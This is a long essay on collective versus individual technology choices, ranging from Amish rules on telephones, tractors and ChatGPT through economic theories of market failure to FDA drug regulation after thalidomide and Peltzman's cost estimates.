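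The telephone shows why the Amish wanted a common rule. In the early 1900s, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Church leaders ruled against them around 1910, and a group that disagreed about telephones and the treatment of former members left to form its own church. Families still needed to call a doctor or the fire brigade, so from the 1930s some districts let several households share a telephone in a small booth, often at the end of a farm lane.

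A family that tried a telephone for a month would have found it useful, but would not have learned what happens when every house has one and people call instead of visiting. The booth, away from the house, kept most of the telephone's benefit in an emergency, while the walk discouraged long chats and the ringing could not interrupt dinner. A household that put only its own telephone in a shed could not have made its neighbours keep visiting.

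Some Amish farmers in Lancaster tried tractors in the fields around 1920. Their churches soon forbade this but let farmers use the engines at the barn, where a belt could drive a threshing machine or fill a silo. Horses still pulled the field equipment, although by the 1950s some of it, such as the hay baler, had its own petrol engine. The rule protected work that families and neighbours did together, and it kept farmers from owning a vehicle that could easily replace a car. It also made fieldwork slower and limited how much land a family could farm. Amish farmers generally accepted hybrid seed, which did not threaten their shared work or visits.

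Amish people often describe the rules in these terms. A worker at a gazebo workshop near Lancaster told the New York Times that "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together", as quoted in Amish America's *NYT: "In Amish Country, The Future Is Calling"*. According to *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, leaders told the media scholar Lindsay Ems, who began studying the Amish in 2012, that they also feared new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose.

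### The cost of disagreeing

The rules bind people who accepted them at baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. A member who keeps a forbidden tool first gets a visit and a warning. Those who still refuse to give it up may be excommunicated and shunned, which means other members will not eat at the same table or do certain kinds of business with them. Children have not promised anything, but they grow up under their parents' rules. Members do not have equal influence, since only men can be ministers.

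In an Amish district the penalty falls on people who adopt a tool, while in Mill's factory it fell on the worker who refused the tenth hour. Someone who wants a car may have to give up a community, a job and easy contact with family. *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress* (Murphy, 2026) profiles Lovina Zook, who fled that life and now reaches millions of people with technology it had forbidden her. People who stay may also want more than the rules allow. An Amish deli owner who kept his accounts in pencil told Michigan Public that he would love to have QuickBooks, an accounting program.

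Compromises do not always last. For about 20 years Allen Hoover has sold a restricted computer to "Plain" communities (the Amish and similar churches). Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people queued to see it at a trade fair, and that some communities then banned it for being too close to the world of computers. More often, communities accepted it, grew dissatisfied because they could not add programs, made their own machines and then drifted onto the internet. Members could see and object to each step, but they did not necessarily foresee the result.

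### Whether other groups could copy the Amish

The Amish process depends on members agreeing about what they want to protect. A church district can ask whether a telephone will weaken its community because its members already believe that the community matters more than convenience. A town whose residents disagree about religion, work and family life has no such test. Schools and employers now make binding decisions about AI for people who have far less in common than an Amish congregation. The process also suits small groups, because a few dozen families can see how a tool affects one another, while a nation has to rely on surveys and on people who claim to speak for everyone.

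The Amish also depend on an outside economy where people make different choices about technology. Other people developed the telephone network, the hospitals and the engines, and the Amish could watch the effects before deciding. That dependence has grown as farmland has become scarce. Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017) describes large families with too little land for their children to farm, and businesses that want the benefits of the internet. A shop with outside customers cannot decide how to communicate entirely on its own, because those customers may expect email.

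The economic historian Joel Mokyr raises a more general objection to group decisions, which is that people who stand to lose from a tool can use them to block it. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, describes a society's choice about a new technique as a mixture of three methods:

*G* = α*M* + β*D* + (1 − α − β)*V*

*M* is the market's result, *D* is the decision of an authority such as a court, a parliament or a panel of experts, and *V* is the result of a vote. The weights α and β describe how many choices each method settles. People who would lose in the market have a reason to fight for a smaller α, so disputes are often about both the machine and who decides.

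Suppose a machine is worth $100 more than its price to each of 30 households in a village, and costs each of the other 70 households $20 in lost work. The village would vote 70 to 30 to ban it, even though the gains of $3,000 exceed the losses of $1,400. If each of the 70 lost $60 instead, the losses would be $4,200 and a ban would leave the village better off, but the 30 would still buy the machine if left to themselves. Mokyr recognises both possibilities, arguing that resistance can be rational and sometimes provides useful stability, and also that markets can miss good inventions that need large investments or coordination.

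Griliches reported that some states used their police powers to keep out large hybrid corn seed companies and protect a local seed industry, and that this hurt farmers. The Amish ban on field tractors fits this pattern less well, because the ministers who upheld it were mostly farmers and had to plough with horses too. But they could still have acted from self-interest, since they may have valued the authority that the rules gave them.

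Some writers now want others to decide about technology together, as the Amish do. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes the term "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), where it means the choices cultures make about which technologies to live with. The essay argues that every culture makes such choices, but that the Amish are unusual in knowing that they do. Americans tend to let a technology spread and only then ask about its ethics. The essay calls for people to start with how they wish to live and then decide what AI is for.

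It mainly argues against the idea that one set of values could guide AI for everyone. It examines an experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which received funding from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. About 500 Americans told a chatbot how ChatGPT should answer difficult moral questions. The chatbot turned their reasons into short statements of value, and participants voted on which value was wiser in a given situation. About 89% agreed that the system had represented their value fairly, even when that value did not win.

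The essay calls this probably the best proposal of its kind but objects that whoever frames the options holds the power. In one test conversation, a parent said their son hated taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and was bored at school. The chatbot suggested talking to the doctor and asking what a good school day would look like. The author might have told a fellow father to take the boy out of school, and doubts that a company would risk letting its chatbot give such advice.

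That is a good reason to doubt that a single company can speak for everybody, but a local group has a similar problem. Someone in a congregation or a town also frames the options, and a dissenter may find a neighbour harder to ignore than a chatbot. A small group also can't do much about how a company designs its AI, but it can choose whether to use a product and under what limits, much as the Amish did with a telephone network that others had built.

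### Amish churches and AI

Amish districts already face this choice. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a New York Magazine report by Erik German excerpted on the website QOSHE, counts about 2,600 Amish churches in the United States, each making its own decisions about hardware and software. German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and an internet service with religious filters. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who took part in those decisions, had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

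Most reported uses are for business. Relatives of Daniel's and others in the county use AI to draft emails, review contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking firm employs about 30 people, tested a chatbot soon after its release and came to like it. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." His cousin John, 19, values the limits as well. Because he has access only at work, he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, and at home he rides a horse or feeds the chickens.

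These users are a small minority even in Holmes County. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites estimates by Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center that fewer than half of the Amish there are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. They tend to belong to larger, more permissive communities and to use generative AI for commercial reasons. An Amish reader of the site commented that she had never heard of the 1-800-CHATGPT telephone service.

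That service lets people use AI without a screen. Lewis Wengerd, John's brother, needed to research an excavating machine for his employer but had no computer nearby. His church bans smartphones, so he called ChatGPT from his flip phone. Rules about devices had kept most internet use at the workplace, but they don't confine a chatbot that people can call from an ordinary telephone. A church that wants to keep AI out of the home may therefore need a rule about the service itself.

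## What economists showed about separate choices, 1945–1989

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for separate choices on the grounds that people know their own circumstances better than a central authority can. An Iowa farmer, for example, knew his soil, debts and machinery better than any official in Washington could. Over the next four decades, other economists described four situations in which people can each choose sensibly and still get a result that most of them would have rejected.

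### Knowledge that nobody can collect in one place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. But businesses also depend on knowledge of particular times and places. A manager knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. A central office can't collect such facts in time to use them. Statistics don't help much, because statisticians must combine things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to the person deciding.

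People who act on local knowledge still need to know how scarce things are elsewhere. Hayek thought prices gave them most of this information, and used tin as his example. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from $1 to $1.50 a pound. A food company that can replace each pound of tin with $1.20 worth of glass will switch to glass. A solder maker with no good substitute will pay the higher price. The remaining tin goes to the businesses that would find it hardest to replace, and none of them needs to know that a mine has closed. An official who rationed tin would have to ask every user how badly they needed it, and every user would have a reason to exaggerate.

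This is a strong argument against replacing millions of separate decisions with one plan. It is much weaker when a question has the same answer for everybody. The solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide was as poisonous in Oklahoma as in Tennessee, so a single laboratory could test it for the whole country. But a laboratory can't decide whether relief from pain is worth a day of drowsiness, because that depends on what the patient has to do that day.

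Hayek's argument also assumes that the person on the spot knows the relevant facts. Peruna's customers were on the spot, but years of taking it taught them very little about whether it worked. And the argument assumes that prices include the main costs. If a smelter poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, tin will be too cheap, and businesses that respond sensibly to its price will use too much of it. Hayek claimed that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept its main advantages, not that the system was perfect.

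### Small purchases and the Ithaca railway

The economist Alfred Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger railway in May 1959. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in any weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little to keep the line open, and commuters were dismayed when it closed. In a 1966 article, Kahn called this problem "the tyranny of small decisions".

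Suppose 1,000 residents each take the train twice a year, when the roads are icy, and pay $5 a trip. The railway earns $10,000 a year from them, but the line costs $20,000 to run, so it closes. If each resident valued having the train available at $30 a year, they would all have been better off paying $20 a year each, enough to cover the cost. They never faced that choice, because they could only buy tickets for particular days. The railway could have offered a $20 annual pass, but anyone who expected the neighbours to buy one could have skipped it and bought a single ticket when the roads were icy.

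This breaks the condition that users bear most of the costs of their choices. A resident who drives on a fine day avoids an uncomfortable journey but takes revenue from a service that other people need in winter. The closure was also hard to reverse, because no single traveller could bring back the line by deciding to use it more often.

Kahn concluded cautiously that if a hundred consumers each choose something, it is "not necessarily true" that they would have voted for the combined result. The commuters' dismay doesn't show whether Ithaca should have kept its train, because people can regret losing a service they would not have paid for. If each resident in the example had valued the line at only $15 a year, they might still have complained, but keeping it open would have cost more than it was worth to them.

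Kahn also pointed out that getting informed about small purchases is not worth the effort. Suppose a shopper would need two hours to find out which of two soaps lasts longer, and would save 30 cents a year by knowing. It makes sense for that shopper not to bother, but if a million shoppers do the same, together they lose up to $300,000 a year, and the maker of the worse soap has little reason to improve it. One published test could prevent much of that loss, which helps to explain why Consumers Union could do useful work on products as cheap as soap.

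### Hidden quality and used cars

Kahn's shoppers lose a few cents each, but when sellers know much more than buyers, trade can stop altogether. George Akerlof explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. A lemon is an American term for a car that turns out to be bad. An owner learns how good a car is by driving it, but a buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

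Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold. At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers will pay no more than $1,500. Owners who value their cars at more than that then keep them, which lowers the average value of the cars for sale, and buyers reduce their offers again.

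| Price | Average value of the cars on sale to their owners | Average value to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | $563 | $844 |
| $844 | $422 | $633 |
| $633 | $316 | $475 |

The price keeps falling by a quarter at each step. At any price *p*, the cars on sale are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and therefore 0.75*p* to buyers, who refuse to pay *p*. No car sells, although sales would have produced an average gain of $500 each. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

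The first condition fails here because buyers cannot judge the product before they pay. The patent-medicine market grew instead of collapsing because its customers, unlike Akerlof's car buyers, did not know how bad the average product was. Hidden quality can therefore do harm whether buyers are too suspicious of good products or too trusting of bad ones.

The collapse also depends on the worst cars. If a mechanic's inspection kept out every car worth less than $1,000 to its owner, the rest would be worth an average of $1,500 to their owners and $2,250 to buyers. Even the owner of the best car would then sell. So a minimum standard can bring good products back to a market even if buyers can't tell the excellent ones from the adequate ones.

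Akerlof used medical insurance as a real example. Applicants know more about their own health than an insurer does, so when the premium rises, the healthiest people are the first to drop out. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 American families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because most medical insurance was group insurance, which usually came with a job, and many people over 65 had retired.

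Sellers and buyers have found several ways around the problem. A guarantee puts the risk on the seller. A brand lets disappointed customers punish the maker by buying something else next time, and a restaurant chain gives the same power to travellers who will never return to the same branch. Licences show that a doctor or barber has a certain level of skill. But a brand protects customers only if they can tell when the product has let them down. The Peruna brand did not protect its customers, although it was one of the best known in America. Akerlof also warned that institutions that vouch for quality can become powerful and misuse that power. The problem extends beyond cars and insurance, and researchers have since recreated it in an experimental market for AI whose quality was hidden.

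### Hockey players who wanted a rule

Ice hockey players of the late 1960s knew that playing without a helmet was dangerous. In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Thomas Schelling (1973) quoted a *Newsweek* report on why other players still would not wear helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Another Bruins player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he had not. One player admitted that going without was foolish and added: "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them".

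Suppose a helmet is worth 2 points to a player in safety, and playing without one against opponents in helmets gives an edge worth 3 points. The edge disappears if everyone makes the same choice.

| | Everyone else wears a helmet | Nobody else wears a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| This player wears one | 2 | −1 |
| This player goes without | 3 | 0 |

The player does better without a helmet whatever the others do, getting 3 instead of 2 if they wear helmets and 0 instead of −1 if they don't. If all the players reason this way, each gets 0, whereas a rule requiring helmets would give each 2. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who go without helmets almost always vote for such a rule when the ballot is secret.

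These players can judge a helmet perfectly well and can put one on before any game. But a player who avoids the risk by wearing one alone is at a disadvantage on the ice, much as Mill's worker lost wages by refusing the tenth hour. Each bareheaded player also puts opponents who wear helmets at a disadvantage. Some consumer products cause the same problem, and economists now call it a product market trap when people pay for something they would prefer nobody had.

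A rule can be worthwhile even if it doesn't cover everyone. In this example, players who agree to wear helmets will each be better off than before once they make up more than a third of the league, even if nobody else joins. However, each member could gain another point by breaking the agreement, so the group needs a way to enforce it.

Whether the league has to keep enforcing a helmet rule depends on why players go without helmets. If they only fear ridicule, the mockery will stop once everybody wears a helmet, and players would keep theirs on even if the league dropped the rule. If playing without a helmet gives players an advantage, the league has to keep checking. The player *Newsweek* quoted said he didn't wear a helmet because the other players didn't, which fits both explanations.

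A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. Schelling observed that nobody calls a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet, because the league requires it. If he wore it by choice, he might look cowardly. The rule removes that risk, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of injuries.

But a rule that helps the people who agree to it may harm everyone else. Schelling's examples were racketeers who enforce a code of silence and businesses that conspire to form a monopoly. Each conspirator would gain by undercutting the others, so they too want a rule that binds them all. A secret ballot among them would show only what was good for them, so it matters who gets to vote.

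### A standard that people cannot leave

Some tools become more useful as more people adopt them, because their makers learn from experience and users can exchange work with more people. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where many people get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first they choose roughly at random. Once enough drivers choose one side, the rest have good reason to join them, even if the other side would have been slightly better for the island.

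Suppose tool A is worth $10 to its first user and $1 more to each successive user. Tool B is worth $4 to its first user and $3 more to each successive user. People arrive one at a time, take whichever tool is worth more when they arrive, and keep the version they chose. The first person takes A, which makes A worth $11 to the second person, who takes it too. After ten people, everyone has A, and the tools are worth $145 in total. If all ten had chosen B, the total would have been $175. But the first three people would each have been worse off with B, so none of them had a reason to choose it.

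Correcting this later takes a larger subsidy. At the beginning, about $9, split between the first two users, would have got B started. After ten people have chosen A, the next person gets $20 from A and only $4 from B, so switching to B takes a subsidy of about $51, split among the next six users. By then, people may also have spent years learning A.

This violates the condition that people can reverse a mistake. A single user can still choose B but can't bring along the other people who would make B worth having. A free trial does little to reveal this problem, because a tool that nobody else uses may seem poor even if it would be excellent with a million users.

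Arthur's main model also allows for differences in taste. Suppose that half of the users would get $3 more from A than from B if both tools were equally popular, and the other half would get $3 more from B. They arrive in random order, and each new user makes the chosen tool worth $1 more to the next. Once A is more than three users ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* notes that one tool must eventually take every newcomer. Which tool does so depends on chance. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that trying to predict what later users will choose can make this lock-in worse.

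The model proves that an inferior tool can win, but not that this happens often. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies or can set their prices. In practice, the owner of a promising product may subsidize early users, as Henry Wallace's company did when it gave Iowa farmers free hybrid seed. This helps good products overcome a slow start, but the owner of a bad product can do it too.

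Economists still disagree about the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Supporters of a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, cite US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If Dvorak had been that much better, any large employer could have made money by retraining its own typists without waiting for other firms, so it is odd that so few did. Railway gauges fit Arthur's theory better. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same one. If a company switched to a better gauge on its own, its trains could not run on its neighbours' tracks.

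### Whether voters and officials would do better

In each of these cases, people either can't see the full consequences of a choice or don't bear them. The economist David Friedman has argued that this is even more true of voters and officials, so market failure is an argument against government as well as for it. His argument draws on public choice theory, which James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and others developed by assuming that people are about as self-interested in politics as in markets.

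Kahn's point about small purchases applies even more strongly to votes. Suppose one of two policies is worth $1,000 more to a voter than the other, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Working out which policy is better is then worth a tenth of a cent to a voter who thinks only of personal gain, whereas the shopper who compared soaps could save 30 cents. Voters also have trouble judging candidates before they elect them, and may find it hard to tell afterwards whether a policy worked.

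Officials may hear mostly from people with a lot to gain. A rule might cost each of 10 million buyers 50 cents and give five companies an extra $800,000 each. The buyers would lose $5 million and the companies would gain $4 million, so the rule would do more harm than good. Yet hardly any buyer would write a letter to save 50 cents, while each company could afford a lobbyist. The states that kept out large hybrid seed companies to protect local ones may have heard mostly from the local companies.

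Public choice theory is a weaker objection to rules made by small groups whose members have to live with them. Hockey players know the game, and those who vote for helmets will have to wear them. The insurers who backed UL lost money if its tests were wrong. Even where the theory applies, it doesn't prove that markets are better, because an official with no personal stake may still have a laboratory that no shopper could afford.

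Joskow and Noll recount in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917-2010* that Kahn chaired New York State's utility regulator from 1974 to 1977 and then the federal board that regulated airlines. He always considered markets imperfect, but believed that attempts to improve them often made things worse. His time as a regulator strengthened his view that the costs of imperfect regulation had to be weighed against the costs of imperfect markets.

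Antitrust policy shows that Kahn had reason to worry. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled against the merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains, although together they had only about 8% of the market. Two decades later, the government let one of them, Von's, buy the local stores of the largest chain. Joskow and Noll report that economists now widely regard much of the earlier policy as too restrictive and harmful to consumers. Kahn had generally supported that policy in the 1950s, so expertise did not guarantee the right answer.

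### What evidence would decide

A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of running it plus the value of the good choices it rules out. Suppose people lose $10 million a year by choosing separately, and a rule would prevent $6 million of that loss. If the rule costs $2 million to run and keeps people from products worth $3 million to them, it does $1 million more good than harm. But if established sellers persuade officials to exclude more of their competitors, and the loss from missing products rises to $5 million, the rule does $1 million more harm than good. So the same market failure can justify a rule under one regulator but not under another.

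The best evidence of the value of a service like the Ithaca railway is what people will pay to keep it. People can too easily say yes when a survey asks whether they like having a train. A vote on a tax that covers the whole cost is a better test, but a majority can outvote a minority with more at stake, as in the imaginary village that would ban a worthwhile machine.

If used cars that pass an independent inspection sell for enough extra to cover its cost, owners of good cars have a reason to pay for inspections voluntarily, and a compulsory scheme may add little. The case for a legal minimum is stronger if buyers don't trust the inspectors or can't understand their reports.

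In hockey, injury records could show how much helmets protect players, and match results could show whether bareheaded players have an edge. A league that found no edge could first publish the results and see whether players changed their minds. For a keyboard or a railway gauge, one would compare the gain from switching with the full cost of new equipment and training, and ask why nobody has yet made money by organising the switch.

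The best evidence about regulators comes from similar markets with different rules. Kahn's airline board controlled fares between states but not within them. In the early 1970s, flights within California often cost around half as much as flights of similar length between eastern states. This comparison helped persuade Congress to deregulate airlines in 1978, since passengers could judge fares for themselves and the board was keeping prices high. By contrast, the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide had been evidence for regulating medicines.

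## Government approval and technology assessment, 1962–1995

Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after filing evidence of its safety, unless the FDA objected. Before selling it, the company could give the drug to doctors to try on patients, with almost no government supervision. The sedative thalidomide showed how much harm this could do, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA far more control. Ten years later, Congress set up an office to study the wider effects of new technologies, which drug trials could not measure.

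### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, thought the company had not tested it adequately and kept asking for more data. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

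Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but many Americans still took it. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, including 624 reported as pregnant. According to Seidman, the doctors had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. He counts ten deformed babies whose mothers had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. The FDA links 17 such births in the United States to thalidomide from any source.

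Patients could not have protected themselves by trying thalidomide cautiously. The drug calmed them as advertised, but it could permanently harm a child they were carrying, and the harm appeared only months later.

Both houses of Congress voted unanimously for the Kefauver-Harris amendments, and President John F. Kennedy signed them in October 1962. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA and obtain the subjects' consent before testing a drug on people. They also had to prove that the drug worked, and could no longer start selling it just because 60 days had passed. The effectiveness requirement caused most of the later argument, although it would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The rules on testing dealt with that disaster more directly.

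### What counted as proof that a drug worked

The amendments called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. By 1970, according to a history on publisher Taylor & Francis's website, this meant at least a control group, random allocation of patients and steps to minimise bias. Such a trial provides a comparison that Peruna's customers never had. Suppose 200 people have colds, and a coin toss decides who gets Peruna and who gets a drink that looks and tastes the same. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. If 90 people in each group are well after a week, the trial gives no sign that Peruna helped, even though 90 people recovered after taking it and could sincerely write letters crediting it.

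Doctors needed these trials almost as much as patients did. Seidman points out that a doctor chooses the drug but doesn't pay for it or suffer its side effects, and learns little from treating patients one at a time. Much of what doctors knew about a new drug came from the company selling it.

*Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, describes the three main phases in which companies test drugs on people. In phase I, they usually give the drug to a few healthy volunteers to see how the body absorbs and eliminates it. In phase II, they test whether it works in people with the disease, and in phase III, they try it on many patients under ordinary conditions. Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

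Applications for drug approval grew longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Even so, a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials the consultant saw would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

The government also reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, as the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) recounts. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, so experience alone had not driven them off the market.

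### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of whether consumers had gained or lost from the amendments. He started with a fall in new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound that nobody has marketed before. According to his counts, as reproduced in a Stanford University course handout, an average of 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new drugs, such as new combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 to 94 a year.

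To estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. In the model, companies introduced more drugs some time after demand rose, with demand measured by figures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used the model to predict introductions after 1962 and attributed the entire shortfall in actual introductions to the amendments.

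Losing new drugs might not matter if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs of waste in data on prices and market shares. If doctors prescribed a new drug 100,000 times in a year because they believed exaggerated advertising, they should prescribe it less once it disappointed them, perhaps 60,000 times a year at the same price four years later. The drop would show how much patients had overspent. Peltzman found little drop either before or after 1962 and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies' panels and the American Medical Association also suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective in either period.

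He also found that doctors initially bought less of each new drug than they had before 1962. He blamed the limits on what companies could claim, which he thought deprived doctors of useful information. He measured the losses as consumer surplus, which Marshall had illustrated with tea.

| Effect of the amendments | Estimated yearly gain or loss to consumers |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | Gain of about $100 million |
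| Fewer new drugs and less information | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less competition, so higher prices | Loss of about $50 million |
| Net effect | Loss of $250–350 million |

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman, described the $300–400 million as the cost of preventable sickness and death. The figure was based on what buyers were willing to pay and did not count lives. Peltzman assessed safety separately, weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances. This comparison was much more speculative, since nobody knew how often either would happen. He judged that the amendments had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back an extraordinary advance. But he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get important drugs sooner, and he favoured repeal.

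### What the critics found

At a hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman refused because he was not a pharmacologist and his estimate included drugs that nobody had developed. That was a fair answer, but Nelson made a better objection when he cited a drug that doctors often prescribed, although most experts thought they should hardly use it.

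Peltzman's test for waste works only if doctors learn from experience. Demand for a drug will hold steady if it works, but also if doctors never discover that it doesn't. The patients Troesken describes kept buying useless remedies for more than a century. The FDA's review of older products strengthens this objection, though it doesn't directly contradict the expert ratings, because it also covered drugs with no new compound.

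The FDA argued at the hearings that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that deciding which drugs were important was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a statistically significant shift.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed regulation for the whole fall in new drugs. Companies might have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and their customers more cautious even without a new law, and advances in science had made safety tests more elaborate and expensive.

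They therefore compared the United States with Britain, where companies worked with the same science and faced the same scare but did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation accounts for a further factor of about two. In their more detailed models, regulation raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They considered this a low estimate because Britain had also tightened its rules and British companies wanted to sell in America.

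This makes Peltzman's claim about innovation look exaggerated but partly right. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view after reviewing two decades of research. It concluded that regulation had made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop, but that nobody could say by how much.

Whether patients lost overall depends on how good the missing drugs were. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. One British drug in the debate was practolol, a heart medicine that some patients with asthma could tolerate better than the American alternative. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, a danger nobody had recognised when British patients first took it, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

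### Why officials had reason to delay

Suppose a new drug would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 20. Approving it a year earlier would save a net 480 lives. But the families of the 20 could name the drug and the official who approved it. Most families of the 500 who died during a year's delay would never know that a treatment had existed, so an official who wanted to avoid blame would ask for another study.

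Congress reinforced this caution. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that congressional committees had held countless hearings criticising drug approvals, but that the agency could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Seidman compares this with mining, where people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer. But he notes that congressional interest may have helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease.

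A single cautious official could have a large effect. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one person with the power to block approvals distrusted the drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. When managers reassigned reviewers to speed up approvals, associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the agency of giving in to industry.

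Officials also faced pressure to approve drugs. Eleven FDA scientists told Congress in 1974 that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug's safety or effectiveness. A 1977 government report found that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline sceptical reviewers, but it concluded that the managers had acted on their own views and that industry did not dominate the agency. So the risk of blame explains why an approver may be too slow, but it doesn't prove that every delay was a mistake.

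### Faster approval

The FDA began sorting applications by medical importance in 1975, so that promising drugs would not wait behind minor ones. It rewrote its rules in 1985 and 1987 to simplify applications, encourage earlier meetings with companies and accept applications based entirely on foreign trials. Reviews were still slow. The law allowed 180 days, not counting time spent waiting for companies to supply more information, but the 23 new drugs of one main class that the FDA approved in 1990 had taken an average of 30 months.

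The AIDS epidemic made the harm from slow drug approval visible, because patients could say publicly that they might die before a drug reached the market. Patient groups demanded access to experimental treatments. From 1987 companies could supply unapproved drugs to some seriously ill patients outside trials, and by 1991 the FDA had allowed this for 23 of the 37 drugs proposed. Rules issued in 1988 let companies apply for approval after phase II trials if a drug treated a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness, sometimes on condition that they did more research later. The FDA estimated that this could cut the time and money needed to develop a drug by a third to a half. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

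These reforms let people with few alternatives accept more uncertainty, but trials were still needed. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) argues that slow approval may not keep patients away from untested products, because many turn to treatments outside the FDA's control while they wait. He also estimates that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Collingridge's dilemma

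A drug trial works because a few thousand people can take a drug while everyone else waits, but the first few thousand motorists could not have shown what would happen when a whole country depended on cars. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

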